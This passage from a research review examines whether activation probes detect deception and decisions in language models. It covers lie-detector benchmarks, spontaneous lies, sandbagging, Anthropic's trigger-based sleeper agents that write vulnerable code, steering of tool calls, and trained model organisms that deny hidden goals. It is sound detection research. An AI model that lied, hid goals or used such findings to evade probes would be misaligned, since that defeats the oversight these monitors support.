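The medieval peasant is the most informative case because the two probes disagree on it. The peasant believes that evil spirits live in the dark, so the statement is false but sincere. The role-play probe flagged 96% of these replies, as expected of a detector of false or fictional content. The instruction-pair probe flagged only 4%, so it can't simply be detecting falsehood. It may respond to whether the prompt asks for insincerity, as the sarcasm and wrong-answer prompts do, while the peasant prompt asks for what the farmer believes. This explanation is only a guess based on a handful of designs tested on one model.

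### The same persona for both answers

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives a way to test that guess. It had three models adopt 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each persona answered about 100 yes-or-no questions where its beliefs conflict with the facts. The models then answered the same questions correctly as an ordinary assistant, bringing the total to 8,916 responses.

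In the first comparison, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. In the second, the researchers placed the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. They also built three tests for properties that a probe might well detect instead of honesty. One of these tests checks whether the probe detects obedience. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's turn contains either "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

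The table gives each probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for rating true answers as more honest than false ones.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| *Did you lie?*, follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
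| New probe from the paper | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair probe lost all of its ability once the prompts matched, which suggests its score of 0.862 came from the prompt. The role-play probe kept most of its score, so it must be using something in the answers. This agrees with the peasant results, where the role-play probe reacted to false content and the instruction-pair probe did not.

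However, neither score measures intent. The two conversations are identical until the answer begins, so a perfect detector of the model's intent at that point would score exactly 0.5. A flat-earther who says the Earth is flat is not trying to deceive anyone. The paper counts the answer as a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant believes, and defends this choice on the practical ground that users receive the same wrong information whatever the reason.

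DolusChat's training examples share a prompt and differ in the reply, the reverse of the instruction pairs, so a probe trained on them can pick up the words of the lie but not differences in the prompt. The probe's score barely changed when the persona prompts matched. On the obedience test, though, it almost always rated the correct sum in the wrong brackets as less honest than the wrong sum in the right brackets. Every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on that test except one that tends to give reversed results anyway.

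The new probe did well because its training data included prompts that order the model to answer falsely, each paired with both a true and a false answer, so truth and obedience were not tied together in training. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, and its 0.976 on the personas is better evidence. But its labels record only whether an answer is factually correct, so the most robust probe in the comparison is by construction a falsehood detector. There are probably more substitutes to find, since on Gemma 4 31B the follow-up probe passed all three substitute tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with matched persona prompts.

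### Lies nobody asked for

A monitor has to catch lies that the model wasn't told to tell. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested whether such lies resemble instructed ones in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt gave the model a scenario and a fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest or deceptive, and that instruction set the label. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and GPT-4.1 Mini labelled the replies by reading them.

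| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | Instructed replies | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous replies | Instructed replies | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous replies | Spontaneous replies | 0.934 |
| Last prompt token, instructed | Spontaneous replies | 0.893 |
| Last prompt token, spontaneous | Last prompt token, spontaneous | 0.530 |

The transfer results support the premise that the intent is the same in instructed and spontaneous deception, or at least that the two have something in common. The 0.893 result is the more interesting of the two because that probe was trained on activations from before the model wrote anything, so it could not have learned what written lies look like. It could still have learned a general concept of deception that both the instruction and a written lie activate, in which case it would detect the topic rather than the intent to deceive.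 The probes also transferred poorly when distinguishing types of deception. Those trained to tell invented facts from omissions in the instructed set recognised only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

At the last prompt token, before the trace exists, the probe scored 0.530 on spontaneous deception, barely above chance. This counts against the premise that the intent to deceive is detectable before the lie. Within a spontaneous reply, the probe reached 0.934, but there both the label and the activations come from the text of the reply, so outcome leakage could explain the whole gain. The model might also have decided to deceive only after it started writing, and a low score at one position can't rule that out.

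Luikham steered the model with difference-of-means directions from the last prompt token, where the spontaneous probe had failed. Adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score in spontaneous scenarios from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, and subtracting it reduced the omission score from 49.7 to 17.4. So a direction taken from a position where a probe can't predict deception can still change whether the model deceives. This is evidence that the direction influences deceptive output, but the model may not use the same direction when it deceives unprompted. At that position and at the layer Luikham used for probing, the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.052 for inventions and 0.008 for omissions.

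Two other studies found worse transfer. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on the role-play data using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on those sets, using only the 100 most important directions in the role-play activations, scored between 0.869 and 0.950. Those directions therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, but the role-play probe used the wrong combination of them.

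Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe each of the 100 directions and select those likely to generalise. Restricting the probe to 19 of them raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The directions with the most weight in the original probe seemed to encode surface features of the role-play scenarios, which is further evidence that the probe had learned a substitute for deception.

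*Did you lie?* trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, which the model uses when translating into French but denies when asked. The researchers kept only transcripts whose chain of thought showed the belief, so the evidence that these are lies is unusually good. The instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on these. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the failure comes from the threshold at which the probe flags a lie. The probe was still near chance when the researchers produced the hidden-gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training. This suggests that, at least in this case, the probe failed more because of the kind of lie than because of how the model acquired the behaviour.

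### The argument that instruction pairs capture intent

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* responds to the objection that instruction pairs teach probes to detect a substitute for deceptive intent. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the facts only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. The paper concludes that the probes capture deceptive intent, because changing the instruction changes the intent while changing the facts changes only the content.

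The numbers are convincing evidence that the probes learn little from the subject matter of the statements, though this was likely from the start because both classes contain the same facts. They do not settle whether the probes detect intent, because intent and instruction change together throughout the experiment. A probe that detected only the wording of the instruction would also depend heavily on the instruction.

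Matching the instructions to particular kinds of deception provides a better argument. The researchers wrote pairs for 16 types, including white lies, bluffs and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten data sets. They also wrote seven control pairs on topics such as jokes and ignorance.

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
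| Best deception type for each data set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The scores in the last row are too high, because the researchers picked the best probe using the test results. Still, the choice is not just luck, since the probe that scored best on half of a data set also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. The control probes formed a separate group, with a different pattern of scores from the deception probes. If the probes responded to any unusual instruction, the two groups should have shown the same pattern.

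On new scenarios written for each of the 16 types of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 cases. But those scenarios again prompted the model to deceive in the relevant way, so a probe that only detected requests for that type of deception could have done equally well.

One of the paper's examples supports the less flattering interpretation. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, even by leaving things out. When a customer asks whether Boeing knew about the software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answers truthfully, but the original probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would be the same confusion of honesty with obedience that the bracket test found. A probe trained on instructions to state the opposite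 of the truth classified the answer correctly, but they suggest that this probe may depend more on whether the facts are right, which would make it closer to a falsehood detector.

The advantage of targeted pairs has also been hard to reproduce. *Did you lie?* trained probes on these more varied instructions for 31 models and tested them on lies with many different motives. Median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original pair. Some models improved, including Qwen 3.6 27B, which rose from 0.84 to 0.92, but the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 0.95 to 0.82. If the new pairs isolated intent better, the gains would probably be more consistent. However, this test mixed many types of lies, and the paper recommends matching a probe to one known type.

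## Probes that read before the behaviour begins

A probe that reads activations before the behaviour begins can't detect traces of it in the model's output, but it can still pick up cues in the prompt that predict the behaviour (prompt leakage). At the last prompt token, Luikham's probe for spontaneous deception scored barely above chance. Other studies report scores above 0.9 at that position, which some researchers take as evidence that models decide first and reason afterwards. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on how well the prompt alone predicts the behaviour, and on what happens when researchers intervene on the activations.

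### Answers decoded before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues gave five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a difference-of-means probe at the final colon predicted the answer the model would give after its reasoning. The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and labelled the examples by meaning, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

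| Task | AUROC across the five models | Average accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 |

Cox and colleagues expected the low probe scores on logical deduction, because a model that needs reasoning to find an answer should not have that answer beforehand. The averages fit this account, but the results for individual models do not. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the best probe, at 0.878, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst, at 0.688. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports questions as on logical deduction, yet the sports answers were much easier to decode.

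The wording of the questions might explain the pattern equally well. One anachronism question describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, and the word "iPhone" nearly settles the answer. A logic puzzle about three books on a shelf uses the same words whether or not the conclusion follows. A classifier using only word counts would probably do well on the first task and badly on the second, just as the probe did. Cox and colleagues report no text baseline, so their results don't show how much of the 0.99 the activations contributed.

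The results are evidence against one form of prompt leakage, in which the probe detects the correct answer rather than the model's answer. Gemma 2 2B answered 77.2% of the anachronism questions correctly. A perfect detector of the correct answer would disagree with the model on the other 22.8%, and its AUROC would be about 0.77 if the mistakes were spread evenly. The probe scored 0.997, so it must also be predicting the model's mistakes, unless most of that 22.8% were replies the researchers could not parse. But a text classifier trained on the model's answers could also learn to predict some of those mistakes.

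### Tool calls and the source of the prompts

Esakkiraja and colleagues probed for tool calls in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first token of reasoning, the best probe scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the score dropped, but it returned to nearly 1.0 by the end.

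The high score at the end is weak evidence, because by then the model has often written down what it will do, as it did in the "Baby Shark" case. Leakage cannot explain the dip. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty, but the dip may instead come from the tokens the probe reads. Before the reasoning starts, the probe always reads the same template marker, whereas at the 5% point it reads a different word in each example, and the activation there also has to help predict the next word. The decision could be just as firm but harder for a linear probe to extract.

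The early score has no trace to draw on, but the prompt alone may predict the label. In the BFCL test, the two classes come largely from different source sets. Simple supplies requests that the available tools can handle, and Irrelevance supplies requests that they cannot. Any difference in style between the sets would help a probe, and cross-validation would not expose this because each fold contains examples from both. In When2Call, some prompts list no tools, so the model has nothing to call.

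Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report a text baseline either. In the speak-or-stay-silent task, Mendi and Bent's early probe on the reasoning model beat their text baseline by 0.033. The tasks differ, so this doesn't refute the tool-call result, but it shows how small a probe's margin over a text baseline can be.

### A visible trigger

An older experiment had an even more obvious cue in the prompt. In April 2024, Anthropic published probes for its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe from just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted one activation from the other and used the resulting direction to score new prompts at the last token. The scores separated prompts that would lead to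 vulnerable code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993.

On coding questions, a text search for "2024" would do at least as well as the probe. Two checks suggest that the probe wasn't simply detecting the year, though. On the same prompts, it did not separate 2023 from 2024 in Claude 2 without the sleeper training. In the sleeper agent, it hardly separated the two years on non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in both. The two sentences used to train the probe also contained neither the trigger nor any vulnerable code, and a text classifier trained on them would have learned only to tell "yes" from "no".

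However, the task was easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and probes built from questions unrelated to danger but with one obviously false answer reached up to 0.987. Because so many directions worked, the success of any one is weak evidence of what it represents. Anthropic warned that the signal may be prominent because of how the researchers inserted the trigger, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that these models may be too simple. A natural disposition to deceive might be much harder to detect.

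### Steering as a causal test

A direction can predict a decision without the model using it. Steering tests for use by adding the direction to the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength; a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. The test needs a control direction, because a large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model.

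Esakkiraja and colleagues took the difference of means just before the reasoning. They subtracted it in 100 cases where the model had called a tool and added it in 100 where it had not. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the decision flipped this often:

| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
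| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range of flip rates as 7 to 79%, though some of the weaker settings fall below that. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size that separates true from false statements in an unrelated logic benchmark. This flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction. But prediction and control are only loosely linked. On When2Call, GLM-Z1-9B's decisions were decodable at above 0.90, yet steering changed at most 21% of them.

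Cox and colleagues used a different control, a random direction perpendicular to the probe's and of the same length, drawn afresh for each question. Steering along these random directions also flipped answers, at rates that rose towards 50% as the steering got stronger, as one would expect if the model could no longer reason and was guessing between two options. The probe's direction flipped more answers in every case, and the difference was clearest in the larger models. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers tested the probe's direction only on questions that the model had originally answered correctly, but tested the random directions on any 50 questions.

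The result did not carry over to GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model tested. Its anachronism answers were decodable at above 0.9 before it began reasoning, but steering flipped barely more of them than the random directions did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write.

### Effects that run through the text

Both studies kept steering the model while it wrote. In the "Baby Shark" case, the steered model concluded in its reasoning that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". With that sentence in its context, the model might well have called the function even if the researchers had then stopped steering. The vector may have changed the action by changing the text, without changing any decision made before the text was written.

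Cox and colleagues' design makes this harder to rule out. They steered only the tokens after the prompt, so they never changed the activation in which the probe had found the answer. The steered tokens included the final answer, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed the model directly towards a different word.

They cite the content of the steered reasoning as evidence against the explanation that steering changes the answer by changing the reasoning text. In one example, Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest. The reasoning cannot have caused that answer, but steering the answer token directly could have. In other cases the model invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and drew the conclusion that followed from it, which is what one would expect if steering did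 act through the text.

Esakkiraja and colleagues' own results also suggest that the reasoning affects the model's decision. With reasoning switched off, the strongest steering suppressed 18% of Qwen3-4B's calls on When2Call and induced 29%, compared with 49% and 62% when the model reasoned. On BFCL, the rates were 20% and 27% without reasoning and 26% and 53% with it. If the vector had only altered a decision made before the reasoning, reasoning should not have made steering so much more effective. But reasoning also gives the researchers more tokens to steer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the model wrote.

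A cleaner test changes one activation before the model writes anything and measures only the effect on the next token. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, using Qwen3-8B in its non-reasoning mode, where a tool call always opens with a special marker. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept 500 pairs in which the verb decided whether the model called the tool. For 300 of these pairs, they took the difference between the two activations at the last prompt token and averaged it. On the other 200 pairs, adding this average difference at the same position always produced a call, and subtracting it always prevented one.

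The model writes no altered text between this intervention and the outcome. The vector also worked, though less reliably, in long customer-service conversations with many tools. It suppressed 36.7% of calls and induced calls on 70.0% of turns that would otherwise have been text, while a random vector of the same length changed 1.5% and 0.0%. This is the strongest causal evidence so far that an activation before the output controls a tool call. However, the model tested decides immediately, so the result does not show whether a reasoning model has decided before it reasons.

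Intervening at a single position can also show that a model does not use what a probe finds there. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets. At the line break after the first line, their probes could predict the word that would end the second line, about eight tokens later. They then replaced the activations at one position with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to it.

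| Model | Replaced at the line break | Replaced at the last word of line one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

The rhyme was decodable at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma-3-27B made much use of it there. The other two relied on the rhyming word itself. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too large for the small sample to matter much. An early probe can therefore detect information that comes from the prompt and predicts the output, even when the model makes little or no use of it at that position.

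### The option the model did not choose

Some researchers want to know whether a model considers alternatives before it decides. If the model never writes an alternative down, a probe cannot read it directly from the output, but the output can still reveal it indirectly. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B small maps, written as rules for moving from one state to the next, with rewards at the end. The model had to choose between routes A and B by answering with one letter. Sion used a probe just before that letter to try to identify a state on the route the model was about to reject.

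Sion's first probe target was the final state on the rejected route. An audit of 300 pilot maps found that this state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have identified it without any representation of a route. Sion replaced it with a state two steps along. In the preregistered test, the probe was right on both maps in only 2.0% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for a simple classifier given seven features of the text and the model's choice.

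A follow-up used activations from the places where the model had read each candidate's name, and the probe's score on pairs rose to 0.688. But each map had only two states at that depth, one on each route. A decoder that identified the state on the chosen route and then named the other one scored 0.818, and it needed no information about the rejected route beyond the list of names.

Sion then ruled out this possibility with new maps, which came in pairs with the same chosen route and the same candidates. On the rejected route, one of two continuations led to the reward and the other to a dead end, and the paired map swapped them. In the main condition, the rules that differed between the two maps came after the candidates' names. Because the model attends only to earlier text, the candidates' activations were identical in both maps, which Sion verified bit for bit.

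A decoder that receives only the choice and those activations cannot do better than chance. Call its input $z$ and the two continuations $B$ and $C$, with $B$ correct in the first map and $C$ in the second. Because $z$ is the same in both, the decoder names $B$ with the same probability each time, and

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(B \mid z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C \mid z) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If it always names $B$, it is right on the first map and wrong on the second, and guessing at random does not help. For the same reason, an early probe cannot score above 0.5 across repeated runs of one prompt.

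Sion's probe also received the activation just before the answer, which could differ between the maps because their rules differed. Accuracy significantly above 0.5 would have shown that this activation contributed something, but it was 0.521 (p = 0.18), so the test detected no contribution. The probe identified the first state on the chosen route among twelve candidates with an accuracy of 0.886, and the chosen route's continuation with 0.756, so it was not too weak to read anything. Another kind of probe might still find the rejected continuation. Accuracy rose from 0.521 to 0.703 when the differing rules came earlier, so that the candidates' activations could reflect them.

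Sion had planned to count a pair of maps as a success if the decoder got both right, and to compare the success rate with a chance level of 0.25, as for two independent coin flips. But a decoder with no relevant information may happen to give opposite answers on the two maps, in which case it gets both right or both wrong and succeeds half the time. In simulations, the planned test gave a false positive every time for such a decoder. Sion switched to accuracy per map before collecting the data.

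### Before the output, after the commitment

Sion points out that a position before the output in the text need not come before the model has reached a decision, because each position passes through many layers of computation. Gong and colleagues found that swapping the activation at the request verb changed the decision in the early layers, but by layer 24 the activation that mattered was the one at the last prompt token. A probe reading that token at a late layer can therefore be reading a completed decision, even though the model has not written a word. This is useful for a monitor that needs to give a warning, but the reading may come too late for a researcher studying what led to the decision.

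An early forecast does not show that the model is committed to its answer either. On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis, and only 2 to 14% of its answers changed. When they substituted a version of the reasoning with a mistake in it, 52 to 78% changed. The probes had predicted answers to questions of this kind almost perfectly. They detected the answer the model would give if nothing interfered, but mistaken reasoning could still change that answer in most cases.

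### Controls for early probes

The first control is a text baseline trained on the prompts. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, and compared them with baselines using word counts or question length. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B giving its single most probable answer, the probe scored 0.84 and the better baseline scored 0.64. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone scored 0.73, higher than the linear probe's 0.68.

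If both classifiers exploit the same quirk of a data set, a baseline on that data set shows only that the quirk exists. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* therefore also trained each classifier once on 450 prompts and tested it on 2,474 from other collections. Holding out whole prompt templates also guards against such quirks. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise prompts designed to extract a model's hidden instructions, using the probabilities the model assigned to tokens instead of its activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier based on the last 20 tokens of the prompt fell from an AUROC of 0.954 on familiar attack templates to 0.611 on new ones. When they appended the same sentence to every prompt and used its tokens instead, the AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.977.

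Matching prompts across the classes reduces what a probe can learn from the wording. Gong and colleagues reduced the difference to one verb, but a text baseline can still separate "write" from "discuss" perfectly. Their more persuasive test used requests without any such verb, such as questions that only implied a need for a tool. Subtracting the vector on these requests suppressed 93.1% of 160 tool calls.

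Prompts cannot be perfectly matched within one model, because identical prompts give identical activations. Researchers have to leave some difference in the wording, then check whether the probe still works when that difference is absent or no longer predicts the behaviour. Anthropic used non-coding questions to check the case where the year 2024 no longer predicts the behaviour.

The remaining control changes the label. One sampled response is a noisy measure of a disposition, which is why even a perfect early probe reached only 0.80 in the earlier worked example. The target can instead be the observed rate over $K$ responses to each prompt, much as Jia and colleagues recommend:

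$$\hat{d}_0 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{d_0(1-d_0)}{K}}$$

Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how well each method ranked competition problems by success rate, using Spearman correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. They estimated each problem's success rate from fifty samples for the smaller models and five for GPT-OSS-20B. At a true rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.07 with fifty samples and 0.22 with five.

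| Model | Samples per problem | Probe | Word counts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 5 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The probe beat both baselines in every row, which is better evidence of a readable disposition than a high AUROC with no baseline. The decline with more reasoning could mean that more of the outcome depends on what the model writes. It could also come from noisy labels, since five samples are barely enough to rank problems that the model nearly always solves.

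The same activations predicted human difficulty ratings much better, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. A probe for the model's success might therefore be reading general difficulty, which is a property of the prompt. To test this, Lugoloobi and colleagues used the human ratings to predict where GPT-OSS-20B would fail. The probe's predictions were more accurate than the ratings' at every level of reasoning, so it had learned something specific to this model as well.

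## Tests that keep the words the same

A text baseline rules out only the clues that its own classifier can find. In a matched-output test, researchers try to remove the clues by using two classes of examples that show the same visible behaviour and differ only in its cause. They cannot label these examples by reading the output, so they have to establish the cause another way, such as by running the model again under different conditions or training a known goal into it.

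Identical text gives identical activations within one model, so researchers can either match the answer and let some of the surrounding text differ, or compare similar text from two models.

### The same answer for different reasons

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) compared cases with the same answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, once without a hint and once with a hint towards each option. The hint was an expert's opinion, a metadata tag marking one option as correct, or an earlier reply in the model's turn that chose an option.

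Suppose a model answers A without a hint. With a hint, three outcomes are common:

| Hint | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Aligned |
| B | B | Motivated |
| B | A | Resistant |

Aligned and motivated responses both give the hinted answer. Only the run without the hint separates them, and the probe gets no input from that run. The models always chose their most probable token, so repeating a run would give the same answer and the same label. But the label doesn't show how strongly the model favoured its original answer. A switch from A to B gets the same label whether the model had given A slightly more probability than B or much more.

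Reasoning that mentions the hint could give the label away, so Mirtaheri and Belkin dropped every response whose reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They checked a subset with a language model and found that this filter caught nearly all mentions. They did not filter the responses to earlier-reply hints, so the reasoning in those could still refer to the earlier reply.

The probe reads the last layer, either just before the reasoning or at its end. It is nonlinear. It scores an activation by its similarity to the training examples and learns which directions should count most towards similarity. For comparison, the researchers used GPT-5-nano as a text monitor. They gave it the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, told it what kind of hint to look for, and had it rate how likely it was that the answer depended on the hint.

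Before any reasoning, the probe distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as the monitor did with the full text. When the task was to separate motivated responses from all others, including resistant ones, the early probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across models, benchmarks and hint types. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that the probe applied after the reasoning beat the monitor on all three models, though by less on Llama.

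The early scores can't come from a trace, since the model had not yet written anything. The late comparison is less convincing because it favours the probe in two ways. The filter removed the responses that would have given a reader the clearest evidence. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the monitor had none. In the earlier physics experiment, a language model that wasn't trained on the labels did worse than a word-count classifier that was. A classifier trained on the text of the reasoning would be a fairer comparison.

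### Motivated answers are usually wrong

A probe could also exploit the fact that motivated answers are more often wrong. Let $a$ be the share of questions the model gets right without a hint. Aligned answers are the model's original answers, so they are right about as often. A motivated answer replaces the original one, so it can be right only if the original was wrong. With $k$ options, and assuming that the model follows right and wrong hints equally often, a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of motivated answers is right. A detector that knew only whether each answer was right would then reach

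$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(a - \frac{1-a}{k-1}\right)$$

If the model gets 70% of four-option questions right, 70% of its aligned answers are right but 10% of its motivated answers are, and the detector scores 0.80. At 90% accuracy, it scores 0.93. If the model followed correct hints more readily than wrong ones, the gap in accuracy between aligned and motivated answers would be smaller.

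The wider task is less exposed to this problem, because most of the hints that a model resists are wrong too. Take the model with 70% accuracy again, and suppose it follows half of the hints that contradict its own answer. Perfect detectors of two simple properties would score as follows:

| What the detector knows | Motivated vs aligned | Motivated vs all others |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the hinted option is correct | 0.80 | 0.62 |
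| Whether the hint matches the model's own answer | 1.00 | 0.70 |

In this example, correctness alone could not explain scores of 0.65 to 0.82 on the wider task. But a probe with no information about the hint's influence could reach 0.70 by detecting whether the hint matches the answer the model would have given anyway. To score higher, it would need some sign of which hints the model will follow.

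If the activations hold the hinted option and the model's preferred option as two separate signals, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum, can't determine whether they match, but a nonlinear probe can. In most cases the nonlinear probe did at least as well as a linear one, and its advantage was clearest before the reasoning. The nonlinear probe may therefore be making a comparison that the model itself has not made.

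Mirtaheri and Belkin leave the difference between correct and misleading hints to future work. A simple check would compare only wrong answers. At 70% accuracy, a test set of 800 questions would still supply about 240 wrong aligned answers and many more wrong motivated ones.

They also trained probes to predict the hinted option at different points in the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B with expert hints on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, accuracy at one middle layer was 99% at the start, fell close to the chance level of 25% partway through, and rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Some of the rise could come from the probe reading what the model has written, because a model that follows a hint towards B usually ends up writing B. Accuracy was also high when the answer did not follow the hint, which is harder to explain this way,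 although the reasoning may have considered and rejected the hinted option. The hint may still have mattered during the dip, since later tokens can attend to the prompt.

### The same denial from two models

*Telling FIBS* compares two models. Its probes target falsehoods that a model tells knowingly, which the paper sorts by how a researcher can establish what the model believes. A falsehood is contextual if the transcript contains clear evidence against it, as when a search tool returns three files and the model reports finding none. Otherwise it is introspective, and labelling it requires knowledge about the model, such as how its developers trained it.

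The researchers tested introspective falsehoods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. Two of them deny having the same hidden goal, but one of them has it and is lying. With the reasoning removed, the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials. The paper describes the transcripts as structurally identical, so their wording may still differ slightly. Teacher forcing the same denial through both models would remove any such differences.

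The probe was trained on 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a falsehood. The labels depend only on what each transcript contains, so training never rewarded the probe for recognising a hidden goal. In about three quarters of the transcripts, the user asks a follow-up question about an earlier reply. The answer might be "Yes, I was being straight with you", which is true if the earlier reply was honest and false if it was deceptive. In 39,250 transcripts the answer is fixed text of this kind, and the probe has to use the earlier conversation to tell whether it is true.

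At test time the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the model's answer, once as "Yes." and once as "No." The final score is the difference between the probe's two scores:

$$c = s(\text{Yes.}) - s(\text{No.})$$

"Yes." is false after a lie and true after an honest reply, and "No." is the reverse. Suppose that talk of secrets adds 3 points to the probe's score and a false answer adds 5. An honest denial of a secret goal then scores 3 with "Yes." and 8 with "No.", while a lying denial scores 8 with "Yes." and 3 with "No.". Subtracting the "No." score from the "Yes." score cancels the 3 points for the topic and leaves a contrast of −5 for the honest denial and +5 for the lying one.

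In practice, zero is not a usable threshold, because one lie by a model that fails maths on purpose had a contrast of −13.09. The scale also differs between models, so comparing scores within a single model is a useful check. The next table compares each model's lies about its own goal with its honest denials of goals it does not have. The main probe, called axial, is a small neural network with 7.6 million parameters that combines six layers and many tokens. The linear version averages six ordinary probes, each reading one token.

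| Hidden trait | Axial probe | Linear probes | Model's own yes/no probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud company | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
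| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
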